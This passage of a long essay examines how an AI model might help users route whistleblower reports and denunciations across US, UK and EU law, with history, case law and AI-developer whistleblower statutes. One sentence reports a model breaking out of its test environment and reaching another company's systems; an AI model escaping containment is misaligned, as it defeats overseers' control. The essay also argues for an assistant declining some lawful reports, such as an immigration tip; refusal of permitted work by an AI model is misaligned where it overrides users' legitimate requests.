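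| Inspector general (US, classified material) | Secure channel | The reporter's job | The reporter's liberty, in the worst case |
| Prescribed person (UK) | Subject within the regulator's remit; allegation substantially true | The reporter's job and compensation | The easier test, if the reporter chooses another outsider |
| Journalist or other outsider (UK) | No personal gain; a good reason for going outside; reasonable overall | The same | All protection, if a tribunal finds the choice unreasonable |
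| Designated authority (EU) | Breach within the Directive or wider national law | The reporter's job, with immunity from many claims | Little, if the reporter tries the employer first |
| The public (EU) | Authority failed to act, or one of the urgent exceptions applies | The same | The Directive's protection, if the reporter posts too early |

The table lists lawyers only where a statute mentions them, but they are the safest first recipient in all three systems. A user can still go to other recipients after talking to a lawyer, but nobody can withdraw a public post.

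### Routing the clinic case

The clerk's five options look different once the country is known.

#### United States

If the insurer is Medicare, the federal programme for older people, the clerk should speak to a lawyer first, because the privacy exception lets a lawyer whom the clerk has retained see the patient information. The clerk then has to choose between reporting to the health department's inspector general, who oversees Medicare and counts as a health oversight agency, and filing a sealed suit under the False Claims Act. Reporting is quicker and needs no court, but only the suit can bring the clerk a share of any money recovered. The clerk can lose that share if a colleague files first.

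Calling the clinic's hotline would probably also count as an effort to stop false claims, so the clerk could sue if the clinic retaliated. Publishing the spreadsheet is the worst option, since it falls outside the privacy exception and could undermine a later suit. Writing to a journalist without mentioning the patients would avoid the privacy problem but could still undermine the suit.

The clerk has three years to sue over retaliation under the False Claims Act. The deadline for the fraud suit is usually six years from the false claim. But if a listed company owns the clinic and the clerk also wants to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, it is due within 180 days.

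#### United Kingdom

Suppose someone at a private clinic in England suspects a doctor of fraudulently billing the National Health Service (NHS). The clinic's own hotline is legally the easiest route, but it may not be the wisest, because the clinic has benefited from the money. Outside the clinic, the NHS Counter Fraud Authority is the prescribed person for fraud against the health service in England. The General Medical Council can consider whether the doctor is fit to practise.

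The body that paid the invoices may be the best placed to check them, but it is not necessarily a prescribed person for fraud. If it isn't, a report to it has to pass the strict test for outsiders. So does a report to a private insurer's fraud office. An assistant that considered only who can check the claims would choose a sensible recipient but leave the clerk with weaker protection, even though a nearby prescribed authority could receive the report and pass it on.

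A clerk dismissed by the clinic has seven days to ask a tribunal for interim relief, which can keep their pay going until the hearing. The usual time limit for a claim has long been three months less a day. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six months, but only for cases after the change takes effect, so the clerk should work to the shorter limit unless a lawyer confirms that the longer one applies.

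#### European Union

The clerk's position is unclear under EU law alone. The Directive covers fraud on the EU's own budget, but a national health insurer usually spends national money. Many member states have therefore extended their laws beyond the Directive. Germany's whistleblower statute covers breaches of criminal law, which include billing for invented visits. A clerk in Germany could report through the clinic's internal channel or directly to the federal reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice.

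The clerk should leave out the diagnoses at first, because medical confidentiality still applies. A public post about past billing would be hard to justify as a response to imminent danger, so the clerk would normally have to report to the authority and wait for it to act. The Directive sets no deadline for challenging retaliation. In Germany, an employee generally has three weeks from receiving written notice of dismissal to challenge it in court.

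### An engineer at an AI developer

Which recipients the law protects also depends on the sector and the date. Employees of AI developers are a current example. Sayidali and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during cybersecurity tests and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An engineer at a developer in San Francisco might foresee a similar escape and want to warn the government, but be unable to name a law that the developer had broken.

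Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, explain that California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects reports to a government agency or inside the company, but only reports of violations of law. In 2025, it would therefore not have helped someone reporting a danger that broke no law. The trade-secret immunity is also limited to reports of a "suspected violation of law".

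California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects certain employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or over the problem. The report can concern a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. An escaped model that reads another company's files might not reach that threshold.

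Protection also depends on the engineer's job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its protections. They now cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs safety tests probably qualifies, while a colleague in sales who sees the same results does not. The article's title goes too far, though, because Section 1102.5 still protects the sales colleague for reporting a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. The amendments leave that colleague unprotected only when the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law.

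If the engineer instead works at the developer's Paris office, EU law applies. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. The engineer can report to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must by law assess and reduce systemic risks, so a warning about a dangerous model is more likely to count as a report of a breach in Paris than in San Francisco. If the authorities do nothing, the engineer can also go public with legal protection, which SB 53 does not offer.

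US federal law may change soon. On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which went to committee. It would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Sayidali and colleagues report, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed version of that bill with a Senate committee's draft. A broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives), also has a section on AI whistleblowers. As of early December 2026 none of these proposals is law, and the engineer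 could lose their job if an assistant presents the proposed protections as existing rights.

The bill would also leave gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support it but note that it protects only reports to federal authorities, Congress and people inside the company. It does not protect public disclosure or reports about violations of state AI laws. It also doesn't clearly cover researchers at independent organisations that test a developer's models, since the developer doesn't employ them. They also worry about the requirement that the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger, because an employer could cite almost any response as a defence.

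For now, the engineer in San Francisco has good reason to see a lawyer before contacting anyone else. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists three organisations that offer free legal advice to people in the AI industry, and all three allow an anonymous first consultation. Encode notes that confidentiality agreements cannot prevent someone from reporting unlawful activity to the government. This helps less if the activity is dangerous but lawful.

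### How accurately models answer

Tests of legal accuracy give some reason for caution. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools, including questions that depended on the jurisdiction or the date. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which look up legal sources before answering, gave false or misleadingly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers ran the tests in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so the results are a poor guide to an assistant's error rate in December 2026. The tests also did not measure how often a tool sends a whistleblower to the right recipient.

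Expert summaries of the law conflict, which can lead an assistant into errors that better reasoning would not remove. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and name New York as the exception. Bullock and Arnold quote an Illinois statute that also protects reports based on a good-faith belief that there is a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. An assistant that relied on the first summary would wrongly tell an engineer in Chicago that the law protects only reports of legal violations. It should therefore check the statute itself and the date of the version it is reading.

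A useful test would give a model pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. The employer might be publicly traded in one case and private in the other, or the retaliation might happen before a new law took effect in one and after it in the other. A model that names the same recipient both times has missed the fact that decides the case. The test should also leave that fact out of some questions, to see whether the model asks for it.

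### What to ask before naming a recipient

Before an assistant names a recipient, it needs to know where the user works, what their working relationship with the organisation is, and what kind of wrongdoing they suspect.

Legal protection can depend on a whistleblower's employer and type of job. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department's narrow reading of Sarbanes-Oxley had led it to dismiss more than 1,000 of its first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress changed the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. Other gaps remain. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes in *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* that federal political appointees lack the protections most civil servants have.

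The subject of a report can affect the deadline for complaining of retaliation, as well as who should receive the report. The Department of Labor's *Retaliation Protection by Subject* lists a 180-day deadline for employees who face retaliation over reports about food safety or consumer products. For reports about general workplace safety, federal law allows 30 days, so an assistant should also ask whether the employer has retaliated and, if so, when.

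A frightened user may give up if the assistant interrogates them with these questions, and every answer adds to what the provider stores. But none of the questions requires a name. For example, "I do billing for a private clinic in Ohio, and I think it is charging Medicare for visits that never happened" is enough to start with.

When users don't answer its questions, the assistant can still name the likely recipients and the fact each one depends on, such as whether the employer is listed on a stock exchange. It should give the shortest deadline that might apply and suggest seeing a lawyer before then. If someone is in immediate danger, it should direct the user to the emergency services before finding out which statute applies.

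## When a report to the authorities is itself the harm

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to help report the family next door, who the tenant says have overstayed their visas. The agency with authority to act on the report is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the US unlawfully. Even if the tenant reports in confidence, includes only what the agency needs, and is right about every fact, the report could still put the parents in a detention centre.

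So far, an appropriate recipient has meant one with a proper role in dealing with the information. ICE has such a role, but that doesn't settle whether the family deserves what ICE may do to them. This second question is easy to miss in the clinic case, because few people object when an insurer recovers stolen money or a court punishes a doctor for proven fraud.

### What makes a report a denunciation

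Historians call reports like the tenant's "denunciations". Garton Ash, in *Comparative Horrors*, quotes a working definition from the historians Sheila Fitzpatrick and Robert Gellately, who describe a denunciation as a spontaneous message from a citizen to the state, or to another authority such as a church, that accuses someone of wrongdoing and openly or implicitly calls for punishment. Bergemann (2017), in *Denunciation and Social Control*, defines denunciation more briefly as reporting another person's wrongdoing to the authorities. The billing clerk who writes to a health inspector fits both definitions, so they don't explain why denunciation has a bad reputation and whistleblowing a good one.

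The French revolutionaries used *dénonciation* for the selfless unmasking of the Revolution's enemies and kept an older word, *délation*, for self-interested informing to a tyrant. Many of the supposedly virtuous denunciations also turned out to be self-interested. The historian Colin Lucas, whom Garton Ash quotes, concludes that "the notion of virtuous denunciation simply did not hold up."

Four features do more to separate the cases.

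| | Clerk reports the doctor | Tenant reports the neighbours | Someone reports a same-sex couple in Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The clinic can dismiss the clerk | The neighbours can do little to the tenant | The couple can do little to the person reporting them |
| Injury | A public insurer loses money; patients' records are wrong | No particular person | Nobody |
| Penalty | Repayment, loss of licence or prison, after a hearing | Detention and removal from the country | Up to life in prison |
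| Possible gain | A share of the money recovered | The end of a quarrel | Revenge, or favour with the police |

Personal gain is the least useful of these, because under the False Claims Act the clerk could make more money than anyone else in the table without making the report any worse.

The relative power of accuser and accused is a better guide, but not a reliable one. Whistleblowers usually accuse people who can hurt them, while denouncers often accuse people who can't. But Waxman (2019), reviewing Bergemann's later book *Judge Thy Neighbor*, describes a countess in Silesia who left her radio tuned to the BBC, an illegal station, in the summer of 1942. Her housekeeper, nanny and kitchen maid discovered it. They had far less standing than she did, but the discovery gave them the power to have her punished.

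The countess's listening hurt nobody, but the state threatened her with prison for it. A report about her would therefore have been harmful even if it was accurate and the servants had nothing to gain.

### What the archives show

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had about one officer for every 10,000 residents. In *The Gestapo and German Society*, Gellately used surviving case files from Düsseldorf and Würzburg to find out how so small a force learned what people did in private. According to Lessmann's (1991) review of the book, tips from the public started 26% of the Düsseldorf Gestapo's investigations of political suspects, more than any other source. In Würzburg they started 57% of the cases of "race defilement", the crime of sexual relations between Jews and people the regime counted as German. Gellately later sampled cases about friendships with Polish labourers from three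 regions. Denunciation was the largest single source of these cases in almost every region, and the Gestapo's own observation started none of them (University of Oregon).

Evans (2007), in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany*, rejects Gellately's conclusion that German society policed itself. Evans notes that the other three-quarters of the Düsseldorf investigations came from officers, informers, the Nazi Party and other state bodies. He also describes denunciation as "extremely rare". Lippe, with 176,000 people, had between 3 and 51 cases a year. In Augsburg, 42% of denouncers belonged to the Nazi Party.

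Although the historians disagree, their figures are similar. The highest annual figure for Lippe is about 29 denunciations per 100,000 people. Bergemann cites a count of more than 17,000 denunciations in 1937 under a single law, or about 25 per 100,000 in a country of some 67 million. So very few Germans denounced anyone in a given year, but the police still received thousands of reports. Evans also accepts that tips mattered more in race cases, since hardly anyone except neighbours, acquaintances and relatives could know about them. A state that punishes private conduct depends on volunteers to report it, so an assistant that helps a volunteer gives the police information they would struggle to get otherwise.

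Many of these volunteers had private reasons. Lessmann lists rent disputes, jealousy and business rivalry among the conflicts that people used the Gestapo to settle. Bergemann's article tests this idea using a change in the Spanish Inquisition's rules. Until 1500, inquisitors offered Christians of Jewish descent a grace period, usually 30 days, in which they could escape the worst punishments by confessing and naming others. That year, they dropped the offer and kept everything else the same.

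Bergemann compared 171 denunciations from before the change with 297 from after it, all from one diocese in northern Spain. The share against someone in the same village rose from 48% to 63%, and the share against a close contact from 27% to 51%. The share naming someone already dead, which could satisfy an inquisitor without hurting a neighbour, fell from 25% to 5%. Bergemann concludes that frightened people report whoever will please the authorities, and that without such pressure people report those they dislike.

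The records don't prove that all the denouncers were themselves of Jewish descent, and Bergemann mostly infers their motives from whom they named. In *Judge Thy Neighbor*, Bergemann (2019) adds Nazi Germany to the comparison and again finds that personal grudges often drive denunciations when the authorities offer no incentive. But the reports in these archives would have done harm even without the spite and falsehoods, since an honest, public-spirited report of a mixed couple in Würzburg would have done the couple the same damage.

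### Reports that people can make today

#### A neighbour's immigration status

Marcus reports in *Homeland Security urges Americans to report former lovers to ICE* that ICE's tip line receives about 15,000 calls a month. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, has encouraged people to use the line to report abusive former partners. Marcus notes that being in the country unlawfully, as many people who overstay a visa are, is not in itself a crime.

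The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line* reports that when ICE receives a tip, analysts look up the reported person in government databases and refer leads to offices that can investigate or make an arrest. Since May 2025, a language model has summarised each web tip and suggested a category for it, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025). An assistant could therefore write a tip that another model condenses before an analyst reads the details.

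Reporting someone to immigration authorities can have severe consequences. ICE made 49,571 arrests in July 2026, compared with a little over 8,000 in the month before President Trump returned to office (PBS News, *ICE arrests jump to nearly 50,000 in July*). Evident Media's *ICE Detention Database* (2026) counts 65,765 people in detention on 11 July, of whom 70.6% had no criminal conviction. It also lists 23 deaths in 2026 and more than 4,400 court rulings that ICE had detained someone unlawfully. These figures don't include how many arrests began with a tip or how many tips lead to nothing, so we don't know how likely a tip is to harm the family next door. The Marshall Project (2026) reported in July that the government had withheld the total number of people caught up in enforcement since April.

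Splinter's *This Is What It Looks Like When the President Asks People* describes the call logs of an earlier hotline, which the government opened in 2017 for victims of crimes by immigrants. Most of the 1,940 calls in the first two weeks were pranks. Other callers reported an ex-wife, a mother-in-law, and a dance teacher who was allegedly trying to lure customers away from her employer. Several had been accused of domestic violence and wanted ICE to act against their accuser. Some were victims, including a woman who said her undocumented husband had molested her 11-year-old daughter. ICE itself then exposed both callers and the people they had reported by leaving a spreadsheet of their names, phone numbers and addresses online.

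Congress has recognised that abusers use immigration reports against their victims. Section 1367 of title 8 of the US Code, *Penalties for disclosure of information*, forbids officials to find someone inadmissible or deportable using information that comes solely from a spouse or parent who has battered them, or from certain other abusers. *Federal Law Quotes VAWA Confidentiality Protections* (2019), from NIWAP, a legal project for immigrant women, says Congress wanted to stop agents from using abusers' information to detain and remove victims.

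The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an official who receives an abuser's tip can look for the same facts in a database. The government has also begun to read the section more narrowly. ASISTA's *PA 1367 Policy Manual Updates* (2026), written for lawyers who represent immigrant survivors, explains that the immigration service used to describe the section as a broad limit on its decisions about victims' petitions, but now ties the limit to findings of inadmissibility or deportability. An assistant that drafts a tip for an abusive husband therefore can't count on the law to protect his wife from it.

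#### Abortion

Texas lets private people enforce some of its abortion laws. Under Senate Bill 8, from 2021, almost anyone can sue a person who performs or assists an abortion after cardiac activity is detectable, and a successful claimant receives at least $10,000. House Bill 7, which took effect on 4 December 2025, allows suits for at least $100,000 against people who make abortion pills or supply them to Texas, although a claimant with no family connection to the pregnancy keeps only a tenth of the award. Neither law allows a suit against the woman who had the abortion.

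No investigator screens these accusations before they reach a court. A user who asks for help is preparing a lawsuit, and the evidence will often be a woman's messages and medical history. House Bill 7 limits what a claimant can make public about her, but a claimant who is her former partner already knows who she is. In 2023 a Texas man sued three women for wrongful death, accusing them of helping his former wife end a pregnancy. Two of them countersued, alleging he had searched his former wife's phone without permission. He dropped his suit in 2024.

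Even when the facts are the same, people who believe that a fetus has a right to life see such a suit as a way to hold someone responsible for a killing, while others see it as a way to punish friends and doctors for helping with medical care.

#### Same-sex relationships

Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes same-sex acts with life imprisonment and allows the death penalty for what it calls aggravated homosexuality. It also required people to report suspected offences. The Constitutional Court struck down that requirement in April 2024 but left the main offence in place, so anyone who now reports two men for living together does so by choice.

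Reporting two consenting adults under the Act is the clearest case for refusal here, even though the police are the competent authority and the report may be true. The adults have injured nobody and could be imprisoned for life. But the Act's aggravated offence also covers sex with children. An assistant that refused every report under the Act would turn away someone trying to protect a child, so it has to consider the reported conduct and not just the statute.

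### Should an assistant help with any lawful report?

One view is that an AI assistant should help with such reports because it has no mandate to choose which laws deserve enforcement. Elected legislators make laws and courts can strike them down, but nobody elected the company that trained the assistant. If that company blocks immigration tips because its staff dislike deportation, another company can block reports of illegal gun sales or tax evasion on the same principle. Many people who would welcome one company's refusal would be alarmed by the other's.

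This view doesn't require much trust in the person making the report, because officials are supposed to check it. Bergemann notes that democracies treat denunciations with more scepticism than repressive governments do. Refusing to help also harms some people. The mother in the hotline records used the same channel as the callers with grudges, and an assistant that treated all of them as informers would have refused to help her.

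The argument is stronger against an assistant that obstructs the law, for example by giving the tenant a false phone number, than against one that declines to write the tip. The tenant has no legal duty to report the neighbours and can still call ICE without help. A law that permits a report does not require anyone else to draft it, and a human secretary could refuse without claiming a veto over immigration policy. However, an assistant's refusal has a larger effect than a secretary's, because the same model may answer millions of people in the same way.

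The opposing view is that an assistant should decline when the likely penalty violates basic rights. Someone who knowingly helps deliver a person to torture, or to life in prison for a relationship, shares responsibility for the punishment, even though an official carries it out. The archives support this view, because the authorities would not have learned of many private "offences" if no one had volunteered the information. Checking the facts doesn't prevent this harm when the accusation is true and the law is unjust.

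The word "likely" makes this standard hard to apply, because the assistant would have to predict what an agency will do with a tip, often with poor data. It would also have to decide which rights are basic. It could end up refusing to send reports to any government with bad prisons, which would deny its help to crime victims in the countries where they already have the least.

### Three tests of an authority's legitimacy

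#### Legality where the user lives

The simplest test is whether local law allows the report and prohibits the conduct. This test is predictable and keeps the developer's politics out, but the Würzburg denunciations would have passed it. Evans argues that the main instrument of terror in Nazi Germany was the law, not the concentration camp. Much of the terror was carried out through ordinary courts and prisons, and in 1937 the courts handed down 5,255 convictions for high treason. Telling a joke about Hitler was illegal, so a report of the joke would have passed the test.

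Limiting the legality test to democracies with independent courts would exclude Nazi Germany, but it would require judging which governments qualify, and the test was supposed to avoid such judgements. The test can also exclude reports worth making, such as one from the engineer who foresees a dangerous but lawful AI experiment.

#### International human rights standards

Human rights treaties have an advantage over a developer's own values because governments negotiated them and most governments have accepted them. The treaties are also clear about Uganda, which has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's laws against sex between men violated the Covenant's right to privacy.

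Problems arise when the law is acceptable but its enforcement is not. If the assistant refuses whenever the person reported may suffer a rights violation, thousands of rulings of unlawful detention would count against helping the mother in the hotline records report her husband, which is plainly the wrong result. If the assistant considers only whether the law itself breaches human rights, it can help the mother, but it will also help the tenant report the neighbours, because human rights law generally lets states deport people who overstay. Human rights law does forbid arbitrary detention and return to torture, but the tenant is unlikely to know whether the neighbours face either.

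#### Harm to someone else

Under this test, the assistant helps only if the reported conduct harms or endangers someone other than the person reported. The test allows reports of the fraudulent doctor and the abusive husband but rules out reports of the countess and the Ugandan couple, and the assistant doesn't have to rank governments to apply it.

The tenant's report fails the test if "someone" means an identifiable victim. Supporters of strict enforcement may answer that unlawful residence strains public services and is unfair to people who waited for a visa. These are serious policy arguments, and the clinic's false bills also hurt a broad public. But the clerk can point to particular claims and the money paid on them, while the tenant knows only that the neighbours are there. If harm to a general interest in obeying the law is enough, every offence passes and the test again depends only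 on whether the conduct is illegal.

The test gives no answer on abortion, because people disagree about whether the fetus is someone. It also fails when the conduct is harmful but the punishment is monstrous. Iranian courts can order the amputation of four fingers for theft, and an assistant using this test would still help report the thief, because theft harms the shopkeeper.

Considering the penalty as well corrects that mistake. Of the three tests, harm to someone else works best in these cases, provided the assistant also declines when the likely penalty is far out of proportion to the injury. The assistant still has to predict the penalty, but only more roughly than a full human rights assessment would require. A serious injury to someone else can justify a report even to a flawed authority. Where the police are also dangerous, the assistant can suggest contacting a lawyer or a victims'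 organisation first.

Under this approach, the assistant would decline to write the tenant's tip and say why. People who think unlawful residence seriously harms the public will disagree, and they can fairly ask the developer to publish the policy so they know about it in advance. The same goes for abortion, where any policy takes a side. An assistant can explain the Texas statutes to anyone who asks, but it should not help a man search his former wife's phone, whatever its developer thinks about abortion.

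If the tenant has heard the father next door beating a child, however, the assistant should help the tenant report it to child protection or the police. The report should describe what the tenant heard and when, and should not mention the family's visas.

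## What the reporter must know, and whether motive matters

Reporters seldom have proof, because the proof is usually in records that only an investigator can demand. A tenant who hears what sounds like a beating through a wall can be wrong about what happened, and so can a clerk who notices odd entries in a spreadsheet. Whistleblower laws therefore protect people who had reasonable grounds for their report when they made it, even if an investigation later clears the accused.

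### Reasonable belief

US federal employment law has an unusually precise test for whether an employee's belief in wrongdoing is reasonable. John White, an Air Force employee, had criticised one of the service's education programmes as gross mismanagement. The board that hears civil servants' appeals decided in his favour, but in *Lachance v. White* (1999) Chief Judge Mayer of the Federal Circuit held that the board had not properly examined whether his belief was reasonable. The Federal Circuit later explained that it was not enough for White to show that others shared his views. The Department of Justice took the same position in its *White v. Lachance* brief when White asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

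An employee's belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer with the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee" could reasonably conclude that the wrongdoing took place. *Elkassir v. General Services Administration* quotes this test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 2012.

The words "readily ascertainable" can count against a reporter. If the clerk can open the clinic's appointment calendar with one click, the imagined observer knows what it shows, whether or not the clerk looked. An assistant should therefore ask whether the clerk's ordinary work already gives access to anything that would confirm or explain the entries. It should not encourage the clerk to open files that the job gives them no reason to see, because the clinic could dismiss them for doing so.

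A reporter can meet the test and still be wrong. Matthew Drake, an investigator at the US Agency for International Development, reported that staff were drinking on duty. The appeals board refused him protection because he could not prove that intoxication caused the behaviour he saw. According to The Employment Law Group's *Matthew R. Drake v. Agency for International Development*, the Federal Circuit reversed that decision because the question was what an observer could reasonably conclude, not what Drake could prove.

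Some states also consider the reporter's expertise. According to FindLaw's *Good News for State Employers*, Texas protects public employees who report violations of law in "good faith", which its courts define as an honest belief that is reasonable given the employee's training and experience. By that standard, an experienced billing clerk should recognise a common coding error that a receptionist might mistake for fraud.

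#### Europe

Under the EU Directive, "reasonable grounds" can support a suspicion as well as an established fact, but the preamble excludes unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay. The clerk's spreadsheet would give grounds for a suspicion, but lunchtime talk that "everyone knows" about the doctor would not.

UK law protects someone who reports to their employer if they reasonably believe the information *tends to show* wrongdoing. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a lecturer could still be protected even though the conduct he had reported to the police was not the crime he thought it was. For reports to prescribed persons and most other outsiders, the reporter must reasonably believe that both the facts and the allegation are *substantially true*.

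The higher standard makes the wording of the report important. The clerk may have good reason to believe that 30 claims don't match the calendar, but not that the doctor is a thief. If the clerk writes "Dr A is stealing from the NHS", they have to show reasonable belief in the theft. If they write "these 30 claims do not match the calendar, and I am concerned that some of the visits did not take place", they have to defend only the mismatch and the concern. So the more cautious letter is fairer to the doctor and safer for the clerk.

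A letter that is cautious about its conclusion should still be specific about the facts. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal said that a protected disclosure must contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing wrongdoing, so a letter that says only "I have concerns about billing" would probably fail.

### Lies

All three legal systems treat someone who knows the report is false very differently from someone who makes a mistake. The Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information and to provide for compensation to those harmed. Germany also makes reporters liable for damage caused by gross negligence. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison. In England, wasting police time with a knowingly false report is punishable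 by up to six months in prison.

Lawmakers have good reason not to hold reporters liable for honest mistakes. If reporters had to be right, they would need to investigate first, which could alert the wrongdoer, and only people with nearly complete evidence would dare to report. Under this policy, the harm from a mistake falls on the person reported. An innocent doctor may go through an investigation and have no claim against the clerk who started it, so the accuracy of a report matters a good deal even when the reporter would not be liable for an error.

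### Good faith and motive

UK law used to require that most protected disclosures be made "in good faith". In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), Mrs Street lost under this rule after accusing her manager of fraud. The tribunal accepted that she believed the allegations and was not seeking personal gain, but it found that she had acted out of personal antagonism towards the manager. The Court of Appeal agreed that this was not good faith.

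Parliament removed the good-faith requirement in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. A tribunal can now reduce compensation by up to 25% if the worker acted in bad faith, but it can't refuse protection on that ground, so someone like Mrs Street could now win. The same Act introduced a public-interest requirement, but this doesn't restore the old test, because the Court of Appeal has held that serving the public need not be the worker's main motive.

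Other lawmakers and judges have taken a similar view. According to the Directive's preamble, the reporter's motives are irrelevant to protection. Congress provided in 2012 that a federal employee's disclosure does not lose protection because of the employee's motive. In *Tyrone Lawson v. Bowie State University*, the Court of Appeals of Maryland ruled that an employee does not lose whistleblower protection simply because the disclosure is "personally motivated".

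Tom Devine, a lawyer at the US Government Accountability Project, gave the main argument for this approach in testimony to Canadian legislators in May 2023 (openparliament.ca, 2023). He said that once a reporter's motives are examined, the decision becomes a personal judgement of the reporter. A reasonable-belief test keeps attention on the evidence.

Motive still matters in some places. The UK's conditions for telling a journalist exclude workers who act for personal gain, and the European Court of Human Rights includes good faith among the factors it weighs. A clerk who tells the doctor "pay me or I will report you" may be committing blackmail, even if the accusation is true, and an assistant should refuse to write that message. The request itself contains the demand, so the assistant does not have to guess the clerk's motive.

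An assistant can detect exaggeration more directly by asking how the user knows each fact than by asking about motive. An angry clerk who has found 30 dated discrepancies has a better report than a well-meaning clerk who only has a hunch. There is still a reasonable case for considering motive as evidence, because Bergemann's work on denunciation found that grudges often lay behind accusations, and someone with a grudge may exaggerate. But asking about motive teaches dishonest users to hide it, and it penalizes an honest clerk who admits to being furious about lost hours.

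### Defamation

A clerk who is protected from dismissal may still worry that the doctor will sue for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. That risk depends heavily on who hears the accusation.

In England, a complaint to the police about a crime has *absolute privilege*, so the accused cannot sue for defamation over it even if the complainant was malicious. A letter to the insurer's fraud office would more likely have *qualified privilege*, which covers statements made to someone with a proper interest in receiving them. The doctor could defeat that defence by proving malice, which usually means that the clerk did not believe the accusation or did not care whether it was true. It can also be malice if the clerk's main motive was to injure the doctor, but judges are reluctant to find malice in someone who believed what they wrote.

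A public post ordinarily has neither defence. If it seriously harms the doctor's reputation, the clerk may have to prove that the accusation is substantially true, or that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Both are hard to prove for someone who was not in the consulting room and cannot demand the appointment records.

Most US states give reports to the police a qualified privilege against defamation claims. In California the privilege was absolute, but since 2021 it has not covered crime reports that the speaker knew were false or made with reckless disregard for the truth. If the clerk posts the accusation online, a doctor who is not a public figure can generally win a defamation suit by showing that the accusation was false and that the clerk was careless about checking it. The EU Directive protects reporters from defamation claims when they follow its rules.

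So the clerk can make an honest mistake to a fraud office with much less legal risk than in public.

### The duties that come with an accusation

Sissela Bok asked for more than the legal minimum in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980). She identified three elements in whistleblowing, each with its own duty: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. Because whistleblowers dissent, they should make sure their facts are right and of public interest. Because they break with colleagues, they should consider whether a less drastic route would work. Because they accuse particular people, they should treat those people fairly.

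Accusation is the element an assistant most easily overlooks. A clerk who complains generally that the clinic's billing controls are weak accuses nobody in particular, but once the clerk writes "Dr A", one person may have to answer for it. Bok thought the accuser should ask whether the charge was accurate, whether the accused could get a fair hearing, and whether the accuser's own interests had distorted their judgement. She was not suggesting that only people with pure motives may report, but someone who stands to gain has more reason to check their work.

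Bok also preferred accusers to give their names, partly because this is fairer to the accused and makes the charge easier to check. This is her least convincing demand when applied to an employee like the clerk, who may lose their job. The clerk can meet most of her concern about fairness anonymously by sending the report to someone who will hear the doctor's side and including facts that person can check.

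### Separating observation from inference

Suppose the clerk, as part of their normal work, compares the 400 claims with the clinic's calendar and finds that 31 are for days when Dr A was on leave. The clerk asks an assistant to write this up. A poor draft might say that Dr A "systematically defrauded the insurer by inventing hundreds of appointments". But the clerk knows of 31 doubtful entries, doesn't know that any appointment was invented, and has no evidence of what the doctor intended.

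The assistant could instead sort the clerk's account by how the clerk came to know each part:

| Basis | Wording in the report |
|---|---|
| What the clerk saw | "Between March and June, 31 claims list Dr A as seeing patients on days when the calendar shows Dr A on leave." |
| What someone told the clerk | "A colleague told me in May that Dr A was abroad that week. I have not confirmed this." |
| What the clerk inferred | "I am concerned that some of these visits did not take place." |
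| Innocent explanations | "Staff may have entered the wrong dates, or another doctor may have covered and billed under Dr A's number." |
| What would settle the matter | "The appointment system records who checked each patient in." |

The last row is easy to forget, but it probably helps the investigator most. It gives them a simple first step, and if the explanation is innocent, that step may end the matter before anyone interviews the doctor.

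An assistant needs to ask only a few questions to produce such a draft. For each claim, it can ask whether the clerk saw it, heard it or worked it out, and from what. It should then let the clerk check every sentence against those answers, because the model may have added a word like "repeatedly" or "deliberately" on its own. The clerk signs the draft, and under UK law may have to show a reasonable belief that it is substantially true.

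One objection to stating innocent explanations is that they can weaken a good report. A busy fraud office may give a hesitant letter low priority. If the letter goes to the clinic's own hotline, someone there may pass it to the doctor, who could then use the explanations as excuses.

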